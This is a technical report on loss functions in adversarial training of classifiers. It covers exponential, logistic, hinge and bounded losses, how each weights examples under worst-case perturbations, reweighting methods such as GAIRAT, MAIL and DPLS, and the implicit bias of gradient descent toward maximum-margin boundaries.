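# Loss functions in adversarial training: exponential loss, its alternatives and the attack budget

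## What adversarial training minimises, and the losses compared

Adversarial training fits a classifier to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. An image classifier that labels nearly every photograph in a test set correctly can fail on the same photographs when someone alters them to fool it, even if the changes are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. For each training example, adversarial training searches for the most damaging change of limited size, then fits the classifier to the altered version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work uses, and *S2O* (2026) still describes it as widely considered one of the most effective defences.

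Both the search and the fitting need a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an example. Many functions can serve as the loss, and they do not all lead to the same classifier.

### Scores, margins and the attack budget

The simplest case has two classes, with labels +1 and −1. The classifier assigns each input x a real-valued score f(x) and predicts the class from the score's sign. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. The score margin, m = y·f(x), is the label y times the score. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

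Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles every score margin but doesn't move the decision boundary. An attacker must instead overcome the input margin, which is the distance from the input to that boundary. This distance depends on the norm, the rule used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit on an image caps how much each pixel value may change. The attack budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

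For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x the two margins differ only by a factor. The ℓ2 input margin is the size of the score divided by the ℓ2 length of w, and the ℓ∞ input margin is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, for which those divisors are 5 and 7, and four examples:

| Example | Input | Label | Score margin | ℓ2 input margin | Worst score margin, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Worst score margin, ℓ∞ budget 0.5 |
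|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | +1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | +1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| D | (0, 0.5) | −1 | −2 | 0.4, on the wrong side | −4.5 | −5.5 |

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets right, is 75%. Robust error is the share of examples that the classifier already gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by some change within the budget. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Against the ℓ2 attacker, robust error is 50%, because the attacker can make the classifier get C wrong and D was already wrong. Against the ℓ∞ attacker with the same nominal budget, it is 75%, because this attacker can move both coordinates by 0.5, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.71. A budget therefore means very little unless its norm is also stated.

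The classifier with the lowest clean error can have the highest robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the true class alternates from one stretch of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the classes exactly has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. One that always answers "+1" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, so it is better by the robust measure.

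### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss. The inner maximisation, in brackets, is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation is training. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

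For linear classifiers the inner problem has an exact solution, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) derived for the exponential loss in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. The worst ℓ2 change moves each input by the full budget, at right angles to the boundary, in the direction that lowers its score margin. A correctly classified input moves towards the boundary, and past it if the budget allows, while an input already on the wrong side moves further away from it. In the example above, A moves by (−0.3, −0.4) to (0.7, 0.1), where its score is 2.5. The weight update from A then adds a small multiple of (0.7, 0.1) to w, where ordinary training would have added a multiple of (1, 0.5). The same change is the worst one for any loss that decreases as the score margin rises, so with linear classifiers the choice of loss among these affects only the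 weight update, not the attack.

Deep networks have no such formula, and the standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. For each photograph in a training step, the algorithm starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. It does this seven times in total. A pixel with an original value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and increasing it keeps raising the loss, it goes to 105, then 107, then 108, where the projection stops it. Finally, the algorithm treats the altered photographs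 as ordinary training data and takes one gradient step on the weights.

That last step needs a justification, because the altered photographs depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem provides one if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds a true maximum. The gradient at that maximum then gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss too. Real networks meet neither condition, because their activation and pooling units have kinks and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final loss values clustered tightly without outliers. During training, the loss on attacked examples fell steadily. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much higher maximum that another gradient-based attack would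 find, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot exclude isolated maxima that all of them miss.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used, and it can only overstate the true figure. Many later results use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for the model under test, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Accuracy under AutoAttack is the share of test examples on which all four attacks fail.

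According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. Researchers are still developing variants that need less computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) proposes running PGD only on selected examples, such as those with small score margins.

### Why robust error needs a stand-in

The min-max formula allows L to be the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Its worst-case average is the robust error. Gradient descent cannot minimise this loss. Changing the weights in the example from (3, 4) to (3, 4.1) shifts every score margin a little, but the robust error against the ℓ2 attacker stays at 50%. The error is flat around almost every setting of the weights, so its gradient there is zero, and it jumps at the few settings where an example's classification under attack changes.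 *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives this discontinuity as the reason why gradient methods cannot solve the 0-1 version of the game. PGD cannot maximise the 0-1 loss either, because the loss is also flat around almost every input, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

Minimising the 0-1 loss remains hard without gradients. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard in general, even with an attack budget of zero. An efficient algorithm that works in every case would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

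The usual solution is to minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function, in place of the count of robust errors. If the surrogate never lies below the 0-1 loss, its worst-case average is an upper bound on the robust error, so pushing that average close to zero also pushes the robust error close to zero. A large upper bound guarantees much less. In the four-point example, the worst-case exponential loss against the ℓ2 attacker averages 23.8, while the robust error is 0.5. Lowering the average loss from 23.8 to 10 could leave the number of robust errors unchanged or even raise it.

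### The losses side by side

The common surrogates for two classes are all functions of the score margin m alone, which makes them easy to compare.

| Loss | Formula | Value at m = 0 | Badly wrong examples | Well-classified examples | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | grows exponentially (148 at m = −5) | decays exponentially (0.007 at m = 5) | yes |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.69 | grows linearly (5.0 at m = −5) | decays exponentially (0.007 at m = 5) | yes |
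| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | grows linearly (6 at m = −5) | exactly 0 from m = 1 | yes |
| Square | (1 − m)² | 1 | grows quadratically (36 at m = −5) | 0 at m = 1, then rises again (16 at m = 5) | yes |
| Ramp of width ρ | min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)) | 1 | constant at 1 | exactly 0 from m = ρ | no |
| Sigmoid with shift τ > 0 | 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) | between 0.5 and 1 (0.73 for τ = 1) | levels off at 1 | decays exponentially (0.018 at m = 5 for τ = 1) | no |

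Papers scale these losses differently, which can mislead readers. Zhang and colleagues use the base-2 logarithm in the logistic loss, which raises its value at margin zero from 0.69 to 1 and makes it an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, call the ramp in the table the ρ-margin loss. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, start with a ramp that equals one half at margin zero and shift it to the right. A shift of 1 gives the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2.

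Unlike the other losses, the square loss rises as a correct answer's score margin increases beyond 1, so an example far on the correct side of the boundary can have as large a loss as one that is clearly misclassified.

A loss is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For linear classifiers, a convex loss that decreases as the score margin grows makes the worst-case objective convex in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The ramp and sigmoid losses lack this guarantee, but they limit how much any one example can add to the objective, which no convex loss that decreases with the margin can do. With deep networks, the objective is not convex in the weights whatever the loss, so a convex loss is less of an advantage.

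With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and the score margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The standard loss is softmax cross-entropy, −z_y + ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)), where z_y is the score of the correct class. With two classes, this is the logistic loss of the difference between the scores. With K classes, it lies between ln(1 + e^(−m)) and ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)), so like the logistic loss it grows linearly for large negative margins and decays exponentially for large positive ones. Unlike the logistic loss, it can take different values at margin zero, depending on how many wrong classes score close to the correct one. With ten classes, these values range from just above 0.69 to 2.30.

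The word "exponential" has two senses in this literature. The narrow sense is the function e^(−m), while the wide sense covers any loss that fades exponentially on examples the classifier already gets right, including the logistic loss and cross-entropy. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) made the wide sense precise by requiring the loss's downward slope to have a "tight exponential tail". This means that, for large m, the slope lies between c(1 − e^(−μm))e^(−am) and c(1 + e^(−νm))e^(−am) for some positive constants a, c, μ and ν. The exponential and logistic losses both meet this condition with a = c = 1. "Exponential-type" is a convenient label for the wide sense, leaving "exponential loss" to mean only e^(−m).

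The exponential and logistic losses behave differently on misclassified examples. Under the ℓ2 attack in the four-point example, D accounts for about 95% of the total exponential loss and about 67% of the total logistic loss. The exponential loss is also awkward to optimise, because its slope grows without limit and no single step size is safe everywhere. Soudry and colleagues therefore have to tie the step size to the starting loss. Theorems about late training, when every example is correctly classified, often hold for both losses, as Li and colleagues say of their own analysis. But experiments on noisy data with the exponential loss itself, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises, are poor evidence about cross-entropy.

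The shifted sigmoid also has the exponential tail, but Soudry and colleagues' conditions exclude it because it goes flat on badly misclassified examples. In practice it behaves more like the ramp, so it makes sense to group the two as bounded losses.

Every loss in the table depends on score margins, while an attack's success depends on input margins. Minimising the worst-case average of a loss may therefore not produce a boundary that keeps examples out of the attacker's reach, and whether it does may depend on the attack budget ε. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) considers two classes that follow normal distributions with equal variance along a line. For the exponential, logistic and hinge losses, driving the worst-case average to its minimum is guaranteed to bring robust error to its minimum only when ε is less than half the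 distance between the two means.

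## How each loss weights examples under attack

For a linear classifier, there is an exact formula for how much the worst attack lowers each training example's score margin. The slope of the loss at the lowered margin then determines how strongly that example influences the boundary.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

Take the score f(x) = w·x + b. A change δ to the input turns the score margin m into m + y·w·δ, and the attacker looks for the change within the budget that lowers it most. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. Coordinate i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score margin, and all the coordinates together take off ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest possible reduction is ε times the ordinary length of w. In general, the multiplier of ε is the dual norm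 of w:

‖w‖* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of w·u

The worst-case loss for any φ that decreases as the score margin grows is therefore

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y·f(x + δ)) = φ(m − ε‖w‖*)

The attack reduces the score margin by the same amount for every example. In the earlier four-point example, with w = (3, 4) and a budget of 0.5, the reduction was 3.5 for the ℓ∞ attacker and 2.5 for the ℓ2 attacker. The square loss does not fit the formula, because it rises again above a margin of 1. To raise the square loss on an example with a score margin of 2, an attacker would push the margin up.

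Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the ℓ∞ case for logistic regression. (Their printed formula also multiplies the norm term by the label, which is correct only for y = +1.) They pointed out that the ℓ1 norm adds up over all the inputs, so tiny changes to many pixels can change the score a lot. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

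### From slope to pull

Gradient descent moves the weights by a sum of contributions, one per example. Example i contributes

sᵢ · (yᵢxᵢ − εu), with sᵢ = −φ′(mᵢ − ε‖w‖*)

where u is the gradient of the dual norm. The number sᵢ, the downward slope of the loss at the shifted margin, is the example's weight. Dividing the sum by the total weight leaves a weighted average of the yᵢxᵢ, minus εu. The εu part, which shrinks w, is identical for every loss. Apart from the overall step size, then, the losses differ only in how they share out the weight among the examples.

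The shrinking part resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but it is inside the loss rather than added to it. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that its effect can fade once the classifier predicts confidently, while weight decay "fails to deactivate". They obtained good results on handwritten digits by adversarial training with a budget of 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the same kind of network stuck above 5% training error.

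The exponential loss has a special property here:

exp(−m + ε‖w‖*) = exp(ε‖w‖*) · exp(−m)

The first factor is common to all examples, so it cancels out of the shares. For any given w, each example has the same share of the weight with an attack as without one. Taking the logarithm of the whole objective, which does not move its minimum, gives

ln(average of exp(−mᵢ)) + ε‖w‖*

For a linear classifier, the logarithm of the adversarial exponential loss is the logarithm of the clean loss plus a norm penalty with coefficient ε. Li and colleagues proved that if ε is larger than the largest input margin that any linear classifier can give all the training examples at once, adversarial training with the exponential loss has a single finite solution, which also minimises the clean exponential loss plus λ times the norm, for some positive λ. Setting the gradient of the logarithm to zero shows that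 λ is ε times the clean loss at that solution.

The budget can still affect the shares indirectly by changing w during training. Halving w halves every score margin, which brings the weights closer together.

### Three examples, five losses

Each cell below gives an example's share of the total weight before and after the attack, calculated for this report from the loss formulas, not measured on a trained model. The three examples have score margins of 2, 0 and −3, and the attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖* = 1. Where a loss has a corner, the calculation uses the slope just to the right of the corner.

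| Loss | Margin 2 | Margin 0 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.6% → 0.6% | 4.7% → 4.7% | 94.6% → 94.6% |
| Logistic | 7.6% → 13.6% | 31.8% → 36.9% | 60.6% → 49.5% |
| Hinge | 0% → 0% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Ramp of width 3 | 50% → 100% | 50% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sigmoid with shift 1 | 47.9% → 69.1% | 47.9% → 29.0% | 4.3% → 1.8% |

The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The worst example is already near that limit before the attack, so its weight barely rises while the other two gain more. A very large budget would bring each example's share of the total weight close to a third. With the hinge loss, each share becomes exactly a third as soon as the attack reduces the margins by more than 1, because the first example then also falls on the sloping part of the loss.

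The bounded losses shift weight towards the example that is still on the right side of the boundary. The attack puts the middle example on the flat part of the ramp, where it gets no weight, even though a small change to the boundary might classify it correctly. If the reduction were larger than 2, all three examples would be on the flat part and training would stop.

In the exponential row, the example with a margin of −3, which the classifier gets most wrong, has the most weight. This helps if its label is correct but hurts if the label is wrong. A good boundary gives a mislabeled example a large negative margin, and the better the boundary, the harder the example pulls against it. Under the exponential loss, this one example outweighs 148 examples with a margin of 2, with or without the attack. Under the logistic loss, it weighs as much as about eight of them before the attack and fewer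 than four after it.

### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, the slope of the loss at the attacked margin still multiplies each example's contribution to the weight update. For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is one minus the probability the network assigns to that class, so, like the logistic slope, it cannot exceed 1. An example's contribution also depends on how its attacked margin changes with the network's weights. This change varies in size and direction, so the slope alone no longer determines the contribution.

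For a neural network, the attack no longer reduces every margin by the same ε‖w‖*. Each example has its own reduction Δᵢ, which depends on how steeply the network's scores change around that input. The worst-case exponential loss for an example with clean margin mᵢ becomes exp(Δᵢ)·exp(−mᵢ). Because exp(Δᵢ) differs between examples, it doesn't cancel when the weights are normalized, and the logarithm of the total loss no longer splits into a clean loss and a norm penalty. Two examples with equal clean margins and reductions of 0.5 and 3 would have equal weights without an attack, but under attack the second would weigh about 12 times as much.

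A bound on the reduction in margin can replace the exact value. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, used Lipschitz constants, which are the fastest rates at which the class scores can change with the input. An image is safe if its score margin exceeds ε times the sum of the correct class's constant and the largest constant of any class. These constants are hard to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues used the local gradient instead, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Still, the training methods that left many test images short of the estimated margin requirement also had low accuracy under AutoAttack.

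*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) measured how far an attack moved the class scores of CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned the first group too thoroughly. That may be right, but an image close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it, so some of the difference could come from grouping the images by whether the attack succeeded.

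### Extra weight near the boundary

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed GAIRAT, a method that puts extra weight on the worst cases. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should focus on images near the decision boundary. They also described a "blocking effect", in which a network trained on the highest-loss inputs learns to avoid high losses, making the size of the loss a poorer guide to which examples matter.

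GAIRAT therefore multiplies each example's loss by an explicit weight. It counts the number of PGD steps, κ out of a maximum K, at which the network still classifies the image correctly, and sets the weight to

(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

before normalising. With λ = 0, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network already gets wrong, 0.5 for one that holds out for half the steps and about 0.00005 for one that survives them all. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point.

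Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that a step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. Their method, MAIL, instead uses a probabilistic margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The version built on plain adversarial training passes this margin through a steep sigmoid centred at −0.5, so it weights confident mistakes more heavily than images on the boundary. Before normalisation, an attacked image that the network gets wrong with full confidence has a weight of 0.993, and one exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.007.

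Stronger attacks undid most of the apparent gains. Wang, Liu and colleagues themselves reported these accuracies for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL applied to TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% |

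TRADES, from the 2019 trade-off paper, adds a term for stability under attack to the clean loss. When combined with TRADES, MAIL reweights only that term. This is the only combination in the table where reweighting improved accuracy under AutoAttack.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed the problem with a small change to PGD. When they multiplied the network's class scores by 10 inside the attack, GAIRAT's accuracy fell from about 54% to 44%, below the roughly 46% of plain adversarial training under its own worst attack. The GAIRAT paper had conceded that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks. GAIRAT's gains under PGD are therefore not evidence of greater robustness.

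Kanai and colleagues found that plain adversarial training produced two clusters of training images, one with large score margins and one with margins near zero. The reweighting methods produced a single cluster near zero, because they lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones.

A simplified model suggests why larger weights do little to increase margins. If gradient descent could move the class scores directly, the score margin under cross-entropy would eventually grow like the logarithm of the example's weight times the training time. Multiplying the weight by 10 would add only about 2.3 to the margin. Kanai and colleagues proved that a one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, eventually gives twice the margin of cross-entropy in this model, whatever the weights. They applied that loss to the 40% of images in each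 batch with the smallest margins under attack and kept cross-entropy for the others. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.4%, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training, 39.6% for MAIL and 37.7% for GAIRAT. Extra attention to difficult examples can therefore help, but the gain was modest and came from a different loss rather than larger weights. Using the new loss on every image increased the margins further but widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

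### Less weight on hard examples

The opposite policy, giving hard examples less weight, has better support. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Liu, Huang and colleagues ranked training images by their average loss under attack over all of training. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images were ambiguous or mislabelled. Networks trained on the 10,000 hardest images showed severe robust overfitting, meaning that robust test accuracy fell while robust training loss kept improving. Networks trained on the 10,000 easiest images did not overfit in this way. In training on the full set, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, as robust test error was rising.

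They also proved that, for logistic regression with many more input dimensions than examples, training on classes that lie closer together gives a higher robust test error. This disadvantage grows with ε as long as the attacked training data remain separable. The theorem treats examples as "hard" if they are close to the other class and does not cover mislabelled ones, so it accounts for only part of the experimental results. In a fast variant of adversarial training, they weighted each image by the probability the model gave its correct class under attack, which is roughly the reverse of GAIRAT. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%.

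In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues consider a linear classifier with cross-entropy and two correctly classified examples, at distances d₁ and d₂ from the boundary. They prove in their first theorem that an attack widens the gap between the sizes of the two examples' gradients if ε is less than (d₁ + d₂)/2. This is consistent with the logistic row of the table, where the hardest example loses share, because the gap can widen while the ratio shrinks. For example, when an attack reduces margins of 0.5 and 3 by 1 each, the difference between the logistic slopes grows from 0.33 to 0.50, while their ratio falls from 8.0 to 5.2.

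Two further theorems model hard examples as having no feature that survives an attack, only fragile features and one that the classifier can memorise. Adding such examples to the training set then lowers robust accuracy on normal and hard test data alike. Much of that conclusion is built into the assumption, so the experiments matter more:

- Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, though clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.
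- Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images after training on them, and about 0% if those images were left out.
- Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Ordinary training on the same number of hard images, by contrast, gave 77.60% clean accuracy.
- Shuffling the labels of the 5,000 hardest images had little effect on robust accuracy.

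The last result suggests that the labels of these images contribute almost nothing to robustness. Pruning up to about 20% of the data helped, but pruning more did harm, and the best cut-off varied with the attack budget.

Lee and colleagues therefore proposed difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). For the first 90 epochs (passes through the data), the algorithm records how often the network misclassifies each clean image. After that, the easiest images keep a target probability of 1 for the correct class, and the target for other images falls in proportion to their difficulty. In the two-class case, a target of 0.9 reduces the pull of a badly misclassified example only slightly, from about 1 to about 0.9. But the pull vanishes once the margin reaches 2.2, so training no longer pushes the network to become ever more confident about the example.

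On CIFAR-10, under a strong automated attack called A³, robust accuracy was:

| ℓ∞ budget (0-to-255 scale) | Plain adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing for all | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| 4 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 71.55% | 74.01% |
| 2 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 83.13% | 84.51% |

The gain over plain training shrinks from 2.2 points at the largest budget to 1.5 at the smallest, and clean accuracy barely changes. Smoothing all examples equally does little, so matching the smoothing to their difficulty matters. In a longer training run, however, DPLS reached 53.98%, only slightly more than the 53.49% from a general remedy for robust overfitting that combines distillation with weight averaging. Some of the benefit of DPLS may therefore come from preventing overfitting in general.

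These results don't contradict those of Kanai and colleagues, because the two papers mean different things by "hard". Kanai and colleagues select the 40% of a batch with the smallest margins under attack, which includes many images that the network can learn to defend. Lee and colleagues apply the most smoothing to images that the network keeps getting wrong even without an attack. Liu and colleagues added training images in order from easiest to hardest and found that the extra, harder images improved robustness, but only if they stopped training early.

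## The boundary gradient descent reaches on separable data

When a linear classifier can get every training example right, many different boundaries have zero training error. The one that training reaches depends on the loss and the training algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach one particular solution among many is called its implicit bias. This bias matters for robustness because boundaries with zero training error can lie at very different distances from the examples.

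The maximum-margin boundary is the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible, at a distance γ. An attacker with a budget below γ cannot change how this boundary classifies any training example. With a budget above γ, the attacker can make every linear classifier misclassify at least one training example. The classifiers below have the form f(x) = w·x, with no constant term.

### Training without an attack

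Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an exponential-type loss finds the ℓ2 maximum-margin boundary on any separable dataset, although nothing in the loss mentions distance. The weights never settle. Once w separates the data, making it longer always lowers the loss, so its length grows without limit. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The direction of w then approaches that of ŵ at a rate of 1/ln t, which is extremely slow, while the loss falls like 1/t.

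Gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary because of the loss's exponential tail. Suppose two examples have score margins of g and 1.5g, and g grows during training. The nearer example contributes e^(0.5g) times as much to the gradient as the other, which is 148 times at g = 10 and about 22,000 times at g = 20. Eventually only the nearest examples matter, and w becomes a positive combination of them, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary. If the loss instead has a polynomial tail and falls like 1/m, the nearer example contributes 2.25 times as much at every g, so distant examples continue to influence the boundary forever. According to Soudry and colleagues, follow-up work showed that gradient descent does not converge to the maximum-margin boundary for losses with polynomial or heavier tails.

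A small dataset from Li and colleagues makes the difference concrete. It has two examples with label +1, at (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), and two with label −1, at (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1). Multiplying each input by its label gives

(−0.5, 1), (2, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1)

and the classifier is right wherever w has a positive product with the vector. All four share the second coordinate 1. The boundary with w = (0, 1) is therefore at distance exactly 1 from every example, and no other boundary does better, so γ = 1. The numbers given below for this dataset are this report's own calculations unless the text credits them to a paper.

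With the exponential loss and no attack, the first weight settles near 1.08 while the second grows like ln t. After 25,000 steps of size 1, the direction is still about 6 degrees from (0, 1), and the nearest example is 0.94 from the boundary. Halving the angle would take roughly 450 million steps. With a loss that falls like 1/m, the direction tends to (0.30, 1) instead, which is 17 degrees from (0, 1). The nearest example is then only 0.81 from the boundary, and further training does not help.

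This slow progress can be hard to notice. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Their theory explains this for linear models, where growing weights increase the loss on examples that are still misclassified, even as the boundary improves.

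### A budget below the largest margin

Li and colleagues studied gradient descent on the worst-case exponential loss. For an ℓ2 attacker with ε < γ, this loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite w reaches zero. The direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction, as it does without the attack, and the attack affects only the speed of convergence.

Their best-known result is a large speed-up, to an error of about 1/√T after T steps, ignoring logarithms. In the proof, the component of w that points away from the maximum-margin direction stays below a constant, so the angle between w and that direction shrinks as fast as w grows. The length of w grows at least like ln t/(γ − ε), so at any fixed budget ε the guaranteed rate is still logarithmic, and a larger budget improves only the constant.

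To reach a rate of 1/√T, Li and colleagues choose the budget ε according to the length of the run, so that the gap γ − ε shrinks roughly like ln T/√T. (With the gap exactly as printed, their lower bound on the norm of w is no better than zero, but a slightly larger gap repairs the proof.) Getting this rate requires knowing γ before training, and knowing it more precisely for longer runs. If ε exceeds γ even slightly, training enters a different regime, in which w stays finite. The theorem does not guarantee that adversarial training will converge quickly at a budget chosen for other reasons.

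Li and colleagues acknowledge that normalised gradient descent on clean data converges at a similar rate to adversarial training, and it does not require γ. Under the exponential loss, the attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, exp(ε‖w‖), which acts much like a step size that increases as the weights grow. Normalised gradient descent has a similar effect because it keeps the steps from shrinking along with the loss.

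On the four points, clean training ran for 25,000 steps with a step size of 1, and adversarial training at ε = 0.95 ran for the same number with a step size of 0.1. The adversarial run reduced the clean loss far faster, and its direction was closer to (0, 1). The formulas give a final angle below 2 degrees for the adversarial run and 6 degrees for the clean run.

Much of this would hold for any loss, because a boundary that keeps all four points safe at ε = 0.95 must be within 5.3 degrees of the maximum-margin direction on one side and 1.4 degrees on the other. The loss with the 1/m tail ends up 17 degrees off without an attack, but it too must stay within those limits if training drives its worst-case value to zero. As the budget approaches γ from below, the set of boundaries that keep all the points safe under attack shrinks to one, and the choice of loss matters less.

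Li and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, using a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training reduced the loss on clean training images faster than ordinary training did. The effect was strongest for the narrowest network, and it grew as the ℓ∞ budget rose from 0.1 to 0.2. This fits the linear theory, but it does not show which boundary the networks were approaching.

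### How many steps a given margin takes

Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied a more practical target, which is to have every training example at least ε from the boundary, where ε is also the attack budget used in training. With gradient steps on attacked examples, logistic regression reaches this target in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), with an exponent just above 2. Without the attack, the number can be exponential.

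The paper's proof of the exponential part uses a single example at (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c), but its bound, exp(c/(1 − ε)), is too large for that case. The second weight stays at c while the first grows like ln t, so about exp(εc/√(1 − ε²)) steps are enough. The four-point dataset, however, behaves as the paper describes. Ordinary training with the exponential loss and steps of size 1 needs about 10²⁴ steps to put every example 0.99 from the boundary, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 and the same step size needs around 8,000.

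The attack alone does not produce this gain. Charles and colleagues studied a procedure that adds the attacked examples to the training set in each round and then refits the classifier, accepting any boundary with zero error on the enlarged set. They gave a dataset of two points on which the margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension. This can happen because many boundaries have zero training error, and each refit may return one with a small margin.

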